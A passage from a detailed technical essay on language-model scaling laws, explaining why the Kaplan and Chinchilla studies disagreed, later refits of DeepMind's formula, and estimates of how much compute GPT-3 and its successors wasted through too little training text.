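| 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | $3.43 \times 10^{25}$ | 109 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ | 404 |

Each row of this table starts with a model size and gives the compute budget at which that size would be the best choice. The 3.7 trillion tokens in the fourth row are therefore not a recommendation for GPT-3, which had a twelfth of that row's compute.

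The text of the preprint contains a similar figure, which can lead readers to the same mistake. It recommends training a model with 175 billion parameters on over 4.2 trillion tokens, using $4.41 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, or 14 times GPT-3's compute. The preprint doesn't explain why this figure differs from the table. Hoffmann and colleagues left the sentence out of the main text when they published the study at NeurIPS later that year.

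To find out what OpenAI could have done with the compute it had, one has to start from GPT-3's budget of $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, $D = 20N$, so $C = 120N^2$ and

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.14\times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 51\ \text{billion}, \qquad D \approx 1.0\ \text{trillion}.$$

Interpolating in the published tables for the envelope and the IsoFLOP profiles, and solving the parametric formula directly, gives:

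| Estimate | Best parameters at GPT-3's budget | Best tokens | Headroom above 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 50 billion | 1.05 trillion | 0.75 trillion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 46 billion | 1.14 trillion | 0.84 trillion |
| Parametric fit | 31 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

The first two rows agree well, and the corrected constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* also give about 53 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The best model for OpenAI's budget would therefore have had about 50 billion parameters and been trained on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was about 3.5 times too large and used less than a third of that text. Its data headroom was roughly 750 billion tokens, if that much more text existed, which is much less than the 3.4 trillion that the misreading suggests.

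In DeepMind's summary of the study, Hoffmann and colleagues did the same calculation for PaLM, which was trained on 768 billion tokens. For PaLM's compute budget, they recommended a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

### A small test and a large one

The researchers first compared their scaling law with the 2020 law at $10^{21}$ FLOPs. They calculated that the best model size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under their own. They then trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. Within the budget, the smaller model could process about 60 billion tokens and the larger one about 35 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

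This was a clean experiment, but at such a small budget the two laws differ by less than a factor of two in model size. The gap is much wider at Gopher's budget. All three DeepMind estimates put the best model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They said they chose the larger size because of "dataset and computational efficiency considerations". A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about a trillion more tokens.

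Chinchilla has as many layers as Gopher, 80, but each layer is half as wide, which makes the model about a quarter of the size. It is also much cheaper to run. The two models obtained the following scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension, middle school) | 75.1 | 86.8 |
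| RACE-h (reading comprehension, high school) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions without documents) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions without documents) | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The researchers put five solved examples before each question in MMLU, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The last two are sets of factual questions that the model has to answer "closed-book", without looking anything up.

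On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of 57 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Neither model scored above 43 per cent in any of those four, where guessing would give 25. Some of the largest improvements came in subjects that depend on knowing facts, such as international law, where the score rose from 77.7 to 90.9 per cent. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of 62 tasks, two of them about logic or mathematical induction.

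Scores on the common-sense tests changed much less. The two models tied on PIQA and differed by 1.6 points on HellaSwag. These results alone would be weak evidence that the revised split mattered.

Chinchilla also outperformed models from other laboratories. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 1.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla, by the $6ND$ shortcut, yet Chinchilla scored higher on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests with scores listed for both models. This is useful supporting evidence, though those laboratories used different text and training methods. The comparison with GPT-3 is less useful because Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute.

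### The forecast that Chinchilla exceeded

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best MMLU score any system would reach by certain dates. On average, 73 competitive forecasters predicted 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, passing the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

The extra text explains only part of this. Gopher, built with the old emphasis on size, had already scored 60.0 per cent, so without Chinchilla the forecast for June 2022 would still have been at least 2.9 points too low, rather than 10.5. The forecasters had underestimated progress in general, and the revised split made their error larger.

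*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a follow-up to the forecasts, reports that performance after the first year was far into the upper tail of the predicted range. By June 2023 the best score, from GPT-4, was 86.4 per cent, 23 points above the original forecast.

### What else differed between the two models

The test was designed to change only the split between parameters and tokens, but several other things changed too. DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam, an optimiser that uses the computed derivatives to adjust the parameters. For Chinchilla, it used a variant called AdamW and stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested these changes on small models. The Chinchilla setup clearly outperformed the Gopher setup at 680 million parameters, and AdamW also beat Adam at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

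Some of Chinchilla's advantage must therefore be due to better training methods. The published results aren't enough to work out how much, because the small tests don't show how the benefit changes with model size. Retraining Gopher with the new optimiser would have shown this, but it would have taken about as much compute as training Chinchilla.

The compute was also only roughly equal. The $6ND$ shortcut gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla, which is 17 per cent more. DeepMind's summary gives 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4, which would reduce the difference to 8 per cent. The difference probably isn't a serious problem, because by the parametric formula, cutting Chinchilla's training to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's compute would raise its loss by only about 0.006 nats, a seventh of its predicted advantage over Gopher.

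The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also changed slightly. About 94 per cent of the tokens in its vocabulary stayed the same, and the researchers found the new version particularly helpful for representing mathematics and chemistry. They also raised the share of books from 27 to 30 per cent of the training tokens and GitHub code from 3 to 4 per cent, while reducing the main collection of web pages from 48 to 45 per cent and Wikipedia from 2 to 1 per cent. These small shifts in proportion seem unlikely to explain a ten-point gain on BIG-bench.

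Leakage is harder to assess. A model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have encountered the test passages, or something very like them. The researchers warned that this might inflate Chinchilla's results on tests of plain text prediction. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of varied text, but the improvement varied considerably. In bits per byte, a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokeniser, it was 3 per cent on web pages and 16 per cent on old books from Project Gutenberg. Old books circulate in many copies, so leakage could explain part of the larger improvement on them. But Chinchilla also processed about five times as many tokens from books as Gopher did, so one would expect it to predict books better even without leakage.

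The researchers therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the closed-book questions, where they were less concerned about leakage. That judgement is reasonable, but it does not measure the overlap.

Gopher was also a rather weak baseline on some tests. With 64 examples, GPT-3 answered 71.2 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, Gopher 61.3 and Chinchilla 72.3. GPT-3 was smaller than Gopher and had processed the same number of tokens, so the split between parameters and tokens can't alone explain Gopher's low score. If another weakness in Gopher's training was responsible, and Chinchilla's setup also fixed it, the comparison overstates the value of the extra text.

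None of these differences affects the IsoFLOP profiles or the small test at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, which also favoured smaller models and more text. The case for revising in that direction therefore doesn't depend on Chinchilla. The large test adds evidence that the advantage persists at a budget nearly 200 times larger than any in the IsoFLOP experiments. It measures the size of the advantage less reliably, because its result mixes the effect of the new split between model size and text with the effects of the other changes.

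### The limits that the researchers acknowledged

Hoffmann and colleagues had only one pair of large runs to compare and no tests at intermediate scales. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much its scores might vary between runs. They argued that the wide range of benchmarks gave a reasonable picture of its overall performance. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of noise in any one of them, but a lucky or unlucky training run could affect them all.

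Their power laws may also fail at larger budgets. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, but the envelope of their training curves bent slightly. Separate lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of its points gave different predictions. The bend suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated. In that case, the best runs would also use more text, and models like Gopher would have more data headroom than the table of model sizes implies.

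The third limit is that the fitted laws apply to text that is mostly new to the model. The researchers described all their runs as using less than one epoch of data, and their collection did contain more tokens than Chinchilla processed, but some parts were too small to fill their share of the training mixture without repetition. Chinchilla went through the main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, while it processed only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the code. The laws do not show how much a laboratory would gain by repeating text once it had run out of new material.

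## Why the two studies disagreed and how well the revised law has held

The two studies trained the same kind of model on broadly similar text and defined the best split in the same way, but their exponents for the best model size were 0.73 and 0.50. Later researchers traced most of the gap to a few technical choices in the 2020 experiments that distort the results for small models but matter little for large ones. An exponent is the slope of a line on a logarithmic plot, so errors at the small end tilt the whole line. A modest error then becomes serious when the line is extended to a model more than a hundred times larger.

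### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the 2020 study's fixed learning-rate schedule. While the rate is high, the parameters keep jumping around a good setting. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and the loss drops further. In the 2020 study the rate took 131 billion tokens to fall to zero, so the loss Kaplan and colleagues measured after 5 billion tokens was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there.

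This could tilt the line because the best runs at small budgets are short, so they suffer most from an unfinished schedule. They look worse than they should, and a researcher would conclude that small budgets need smaller models and more text than they really do. At large budgets, runs come closer to their planned length and the distortion fades. The best number of tokens therefore appears to grow more slowly with compute than it really does, and the best model size more quickly.

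The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the distortion varies between models and budgets. If an unfinished schedule adds the same amount to every loss at a given budget, the best model size does not change. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, point out that Hoffmann and colleagues showed only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split.

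### The missing embedding tables

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of both their parameter counts and their compute estimates. This hardly affects the compute estimate at the input, because looking up a token takes almost no computation. But many models reuse the same table at the output, multiplying their final internal result by it to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. That multiplication takes as much computation per parameter as any other layer, and it accounts for most of the computation in a very small model.

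The models that Porian and colleagues trained show how leaving the output layer out of the parameter count affects the exponent. Their smallest model has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it. Their largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without it. The largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest, but appears to be 2,500 times the size if the output layer is left out.

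Suppose that the best number of tokens also grows 174-fold, as the Chinchilla law requires. True compute then grows by $174 \times 174$, or about 30,000, and the exponent for model size is 0.5. Without the output layer, compute seems to grow by $2{,}500 \times 174$, or about 430,000, and the exponent becomes

$$\frac{\ln 2{,}500}{\ln 430{,}000} \approx 0.60.$$

This rough calculation understates the problem, because the miscount also affects which models the researcher compares. At the same apparent budget, a tiny model has actually used much more compute than a larger one. Tiny models therefore look too good at small budgets, which tilts the line further.

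Pearce and Song calculated the whole effect from published information. They started with the relationship between the total number of parameters, $N$, and the number outside the embedding tables, here called $M$. If depth and width grow in proportion, $M$ grows as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. The table therefore grows as the cube root of $M$:

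$$N = M + \omega M^{1/3}.$$

Fitting this to the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper gave $\omega = 47{,}491$. They then put the expression into the Chinchilla loss formula and replaced true compute with the 2020 study's version, $C_M = 6MD$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(M + \omega M^{1/3}\right)^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6M}{C_M}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero gives the best $M$ for each apparent budget. The result is not a power law, because its slope on a logarithmic plot changes with the size of the model. With the corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, their formula gives these values:

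| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.5% | 0.53 |
| 175 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

Fitting one straight line through the small models gives some average of these slopes. To find that average, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 model sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings, which is roughly the range of the 2020 study. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones. The same constants give 0.51 and 0.46 when $N$ includes every parameter. So even if the Chinchilla law is true, fitting small models this way could produce an exponent very close to OpenAI's 0.73.

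The same approach roughly explains a second disagreement, about how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 before their correction for batch size. The Chinchilla formula implies 0.155 to 0.178, but that exponent describes only the part of the loss above the constant $E$. When Pearce and Song fitted their simulated small models without that constant, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

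They also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total, on a collection of books. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They then varied the learning-rate schedule while counting all parameters:

| Schedule | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Same learning rate for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best learning rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
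| Best learning rate, one decaying run per size | 0.46 |
| Best learning rate, six decaying runs of different lengths per size | 0.49 |

The last two rows correspond to the methods of the 2020 and 2022 studies. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that the exponent should fall from the first to the second, but it rose slightly. These were toy models that processed passages of only 16 tokens, so it is probably partly luck that the results came within a hundredth of 0.50 and 0.73. The difference between the two ways of counting is much too large to be chance.

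### Removing the errors one at a time

Porian and colleagues took an approach that required more computation. They reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one suspected fault after another until they reached the 2022 result. They did over 900 training runs with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two datasets, OpenWebText2, a public imitation of OpenAI's WebText2, and RefinedWeb, a filtered extract of Common Crawl.

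Their target was 0.88, the 2020 exponent before the correction for batch size. Each row in this table keeps the corrections in the rows before it, except that the last drops the decay again:

| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
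| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

The warm-up is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted a fixed 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At the smallest budgets, the best run ended before the warm-up did or soon afterwards. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up, which made the best number of tokens at small budgets too high. Once runs were long enough for this not to matter, the best number of tokens grew only slowly. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up's length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters, which lowered the exponent by about 0.10.

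Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, but this lowered the scaling exponent by only about 0.03. The best run at each compute budget in these experiments used no more than 10 billion tokens. OpenAI's schedule would have reduced the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent by that point, so all the competing runs had almost equally little decay.

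The final correction concerned the batch size and the optimiser. With batches as large as OpenAI's, a small compute budget allows only a few hundred training steps. The researchers searched for the best batch size and learning rate for small models, fitted power laws to the results and used these to choose settings for larger models. They also found that small batches need a higher $\beta_2$, which controls how far back the optimiser averages squared derivatives. With these changes and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.497. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the fit gave an optimal model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

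They tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio, but they estimated that better tuning at other ratios would have changed little. They also tuned only on RefinedWeb, and the same settings still gave 0.52 on the other dataset.

Porian and colleagues tried to reproduce the published 0.73, which includes the correction for batch size, by keeping their tuned settings but restoring the long warm-up and again leaving the output layer uncounted. They got 0.717. So the remaining error in the law that OpenAI published and others followed came mainly from the warm-up and the uncounted output layer.

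The same experiments suggest why the error was hard to notice. At small budgets, the long warm-up and oversized batches made the loss too high, while the uncounted output layer made the compute look too low. These mistakes nearly cancel on a plot of loss against compute, so the curves from the first and last experiments almost coincide. Researchers who checked whether the loss was still falling on trend, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, would have seen nothing wrong.

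### Where the explanations conflict

Both groups found that the largest single cause was how parameters were counted and that matched decay was unnecessary, but they disagree about how much the counting explains. In Pearce and Song's simulations, it accounts for slightly more than the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, correcting the count removed 0.13 to 0.17 of a larger gap, and correcting the warm-up removed another 0.10.

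Part of this comes from the range of model sizes. Pearce and Song simulated models with as few as 790 non-embedding parameters, where almost the whole model is an embedding table, while Porian and colleagues' smallest had about 330,000. Pearce and Song also aimed at an exponent of 0.73 instead of the uncorrected 0.88, and did not consider the warm-up. But Porian and colleagues observe that the best step counts in OpenAI's plot are close to or below 3,000 at many compute budgets, so the warm-up must have affected the original runs.

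The evidence therefore better supports the account with several causes. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the compute scale of the 2020 study, about a thousand times that of Pearce and Song's experiment, and they reproduced the error before removing it. The schedule explanation deserves slightly more credit than it usually gets, because Hoffmann and colleagues' wording could cover both the warm-up and the decay of the learning rate. But the experiments they presented varied only the decay, and later researchers took them to mean the decay.

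The same causes explain why the 2020 pattern recurred in images, video and mathematics. Henighan and colleagues counted parameters in the same way and used a similarly long warm-up, although they tuned the settings of their smaller models. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.717 for language under much the same conditions.

### Refitting DeepMind's formula

DeepMind estimated the revised law in three ways, and the estimate from its parametric formula disagreed with the other two. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, but DeepMind had published a plot that showed each training run as a dot coloured by its loss. The file stored the exact position and colour of each dot, so they could recover the model size, the compute and, to within about 0.01, the loss.

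They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, so they left these out and fitted the same formula to the rest:

| Constant | DeepMind's fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| $B$ | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
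| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The important change is in $\beta$, which controls how quickly the benefit of extra text runs out. It is now close to $\alpha$, so the best parameter and token counts grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. At Gopher's budget, the refitted formula gives a best model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind built. At $10^{26}$ FLOPs, the old constants give about 93 tokens per parameter and the new ones about 16.

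Besiroglu and colleagues also doubted the precision claimed by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. The refit gave an interval about 50 times as wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind study, later confirmed the cause. The fitting program was meant to stop once further changes to the constants made little difference to the error. The team had given it the average error over all the runs instead of the sum. With 400 runs, the average changes 400 times less than the sum, so the program stopped too early. The confidence intervals came from repeating the fit on random resamples of the data. Those fits also stopped too early, close to where they had started, which made their results misleadingly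 similar.

This correction strengthens the case for equal growth, because all three DeepMind estimates now agree. However, it relies on a partial reconstruction of the data and excludes five runs. Including them leaves the exponent at 0.51 but raises the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues report that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for its 50 model sizes do not match those a standard formula gives for the listed widths and depths. The differences average 7.4 per cent and reach 15.2 per cent. The researchers refitted the reconstructed data with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

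They then introduced deliberate errors to see what would break the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorted the result more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With $\beta$ near 0.37, the exponent for model size ranged from about 0.65 to 0.43, and subtracting parameters raised it. Leaving out the embedding tables is roughly this kind of error, so the test offers some independent support for the explanation of the 2020 result.

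### Whether better text changes the split

Both laws may instead have been right for their own data. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in 2024 that with cleaner text, the best model is larger and trained on fewer tokens per parameter, and suggested that this might partly explain the gap between the two studies. Porian and colleagues report that DeepSeek found an exponent close to Chinchilla's on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which DeepSeek considered higher quality. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.578 instead of 0.50 would make the best model about twice as large and halve its training text.

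Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since OpenWebText2 holds only about 30 billion tokens. Repeated text improves a model less than new text does, so repetition would also favour larger models. A software fault may have repeated text up to four times in some of Porian and colleagues' longer runs on that dataset, so the comparison is imperfect.

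Data quality may well affect the best split between model size and training text, but it can't be the main reason the two studies disagreed. Porian and colleagues obtained both laws from the same text, and their two datasets gave almost the same exponent at every stage. If the best split does depend on quality, this would matter more for valuing a reserve of text, because a laboratory with better text would need less of it for the same compute.

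The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, found that the best ratio of training text to model size was higher than Chinchilla's, and attributed the difference to advances in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues doubt this explanation because their own models included most of the advances in Meta's Llama 2 and still gave a result close to Chinchilla's.

### Problems with fitting parabolas

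Many laboratories, including Meta and DeepSeek, adopted DeepMind's IsoFLOP method of fitting a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the method can give a wrong answer even with perfect measurements. They generated noise-free losses from the Chinchilla formula and fitted parabolas to them.

A parabola is symmetrical, but the true curve is symmetrical only if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. Otherwise, the bottom of the fitted parabola falls slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same proportion at every budget, so it moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope. The method therefore recovers the right exponent but a slightly wrong ratio. With DeepMind's published values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the error in the fitted intercept is 0.3 per cent if the models range from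 half to twice the best size, and 4.1 per cent if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times that size.

Errors of that size hardly matter, but errors in real experiments can be larger. Czech and colleagues read the data for Meta's Llama 3 off a published figure. At the budget of its largest model, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, fitting parabolas gave an optimal number of tokens about 60 per cent higher than fitting the whole loss formula directly. If the direct fit is right, using the parabolas' estimate would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute. The two methods nearly agreed once they removed budgets where the models were badly centred on the minimum or the curve was too flat to locate it.

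They report a larger discrepancy for the Chinchilla data at roughly Chinchilla's compute budget, with 37.9 per cent of compute wasted before similar filtering and 12.5 per cent after it. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's published IsoFLOP estimate of 63 billion parameters for that budget. That estimate is only 13 per cent below the refitted formula's 72 billion, a difference that would waste almost no compute. Parabolas fitted to reconstructed data may simply be less reliable than DeepMind's original ones.

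### Whether the formula has the right shape

The refits so far all assume that the loss is a sum of a size term and a text term. In such a formula, a given amount of extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with 404 published training runs from another project, called Farseer. They found that extra text helps larger models more, and proposed a formula with one more exponent, $k$:

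$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

When $k = 1$, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the benefit of more training text depend on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 overfitting formula.

The researchers fitted both formulas to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. The new formula reduced the average error from 1.48 to 0.47 per cent for models larger than any in the fit, and from 1.98 to 0.88 per cent for longer training runs. When they extrapolated to larger models and longer runs at once, the error fell from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent on their own set of 134 runs, but only from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent on the Farseer runs.

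The extra exponent doesn't change the algebra of the best split, because raising a positive sum to a fixed positive power leaves its minimum in the same place. Parameters and tokens should still grow equally if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. But the fitted constants change, and at the compute of today's largest models the best ratios from the two formulas differ by up to a factor of 100. Videau and colleagues report that their formula follows the measured optima more closely. But they fitted it to runs of at most $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, about 9,000 times less compute than was used to train Llama 3's largest model, so the hundredfold gap mainly shows the risk of extrapolating that far.

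The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the data but poor where a model had very little or very much text for its size. GPT-3, with 1.7 training tokens per parameter, is towards the low end, so the formula's estimates of its loss deserve more caution than those for Chinchilla.

Even with the right formula, the constants may be hard to determine. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei refitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data. For each set, they ran the standard search and then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

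Some of that spread came from poor searching, since the standard method missed the best fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. A better search would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter throughout these comparisons, so their result concerns how good a larger model will be and doesn't directly test how to divide the compute.

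### Near-equal growth and the ratio of 20

For language models, the finding that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates has held up well. The refit of DeepMind's data gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, and Porian and colleagues got 0.50 and 0.52 from new experiments on different text. For Llama 3, Meta published an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, which Czech and colleagues recovered from the plotted data. That implies about 0.46 for parameters. None of these is close to 0.73. The result may be specific to text, because two published fits for models of other kinds of data, one of them mixed audio and text, imply exponents of about 0.61 and 0.66.

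The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure. Small errors in the exponents grow over a long extrapolation, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at $10^{26}$ FLOPs or more. The ratio also depends on conventions. When Porian and colleagues included the attention step's compute in their measure of model size, the best size at Chinchilla's compute budget rose by about 16 billion parameters. A tokeniser that splits the same text into fewer tokens would also change the ratio.

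A laboratory doesn't need to know the best ratio of tokens to parameters precisely. By the refitted formula, the best ratio at Gopher's budget is about 18. Training at a ratio of 9 or 37 instead would waste about 4 per cent of the compute, and 5 or 74 would waste about 16 per cent.

The uncertainty also doesn't change the conclusion that GPT-3 was trained on too few tokens for its compute budget. At that budget, a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter would have meant training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. A ratio of 4, the bottom of the range that Besiroglu and colleagues gave for much larger budgets, would have meant about 460 billion, still about 50% more than the 300 billion that OpenAI used.

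## How much the shortage of training text cost GPT-3 and its successors

The parametric formula from the Chinchilla study, with its constant $E$, size term and text term, gives an estimate of what the shortage of text did to GPT-3. This table applies it using both DeepMind's unrounded constants and the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

| Part of the loss, in nats | DeepMind's constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
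| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Text term | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss | 1.976 | 2.009 |

With either fit, most of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from the shortage of text. The text term is 3.5 times the size term with DeepMind's constants and 2.2 times with the refit, whereas the terms are nearly equal in a well-balanced run. The two fits predict almost the same total loss, but with the refit less of it comes from the shortage of text, because $E$, the loss no model can avoid, is higher.

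The refit probably deserves more weight. Its log-likelihood, which is higher when a formula matches the data better, is 880 on 240 of the reconstructed runs, compared with 838 for DeepMind's unrounded constants and 562 for the rounded ones in the published paper. The refit has an advantage here because it was fitted to these runs, but DeepMind's search for the best constants stopped too early, so there is little reason to prefer its result.

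### The smallest budget that would have matched GPT-3

According to the refit, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been to train a model of about 53 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.992, only 0.016 nats below GPT-3's. With DeepMind's constants, the gap is 0.036 nats. These gaps mean that where GPT-3 gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent, the better-balanced model would typically have given it between 10.2 and 10.4 per cent.

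Even small differences in loss matter, because closing them takes a lot of compute. According to the refit, doubling the compute of a well-balanced run lowers its avoidable loss by only about 12 per cent. A more useful measure of the shortage's effect is therefore the smallest compute budget that would have reached GPT-3's loss.

To find it, call the size term $x$ and the text term $y$. The cheapest run with a given loss has $\alpha x = \beta y$, the same balance that gives the lowest loss for a given budget. The two terms must also add up to GPT-3's avoidable loss, which is 0.191 by the refit. Solving these two equations gives

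$$x = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\times 0.191 = 0.098, \qquad y = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\times 0.191 = 0.093.$$

The model size and token count then follow from the definitions of the two terms:

$$N = \left(\frac{482.0}{0.098}\right)^{1/0.3478} \approx 41\ \text{billion}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{2085}{0.093}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 0.78\ \text{trillion}.$$

Training this model takes $6ND \approx 1.9\times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. OpenAI used $3.15\times 10^{23}$ to train GPT-3, or 1.6 times as much. With DeepMind's constants, the equivalent model that needs the least compute has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 1.06 trillion tokens. GPT-3 used 2.4 times as much compute as that model would need.

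The rounded constants raise the factor to 3.0. *Chinchilla Scaling* traces most of this kind of error to the exponent $\beta$, which the published paper gives as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. At 300 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the text term by 14 per cent. Anyone who uses the published formula will therefore think that GPT-3 wasted nearly twice as much compute as the refit implies.

These factors cover only training. Running a model takes about $2N$ operations per token, so the 41-billion-parameter equivalent would have needed less than a quarter of the compute GPT-3 needs to process the same text. By this estimate, once users have put about 460 billion tokens through GPT-3, the extra compute used to run it exceeds the compute wasted in training. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise argued that a smaller, better-trained model has benefits beyond its scores.

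### Larger models with no more text

The same calculation for later models shows what happened when laboratories increased size alone. The two terms in this table come from the refit:

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Size term | Text term | Compute used ÷ compute needed, refit | The same, DeepMind's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.2\times 10^{23}$ | 0.059 | 0.132 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
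| Gopher | $5.0\times 10^{23}$ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | $8.6\times 10^{23}$ | 0.040 | 0.137 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
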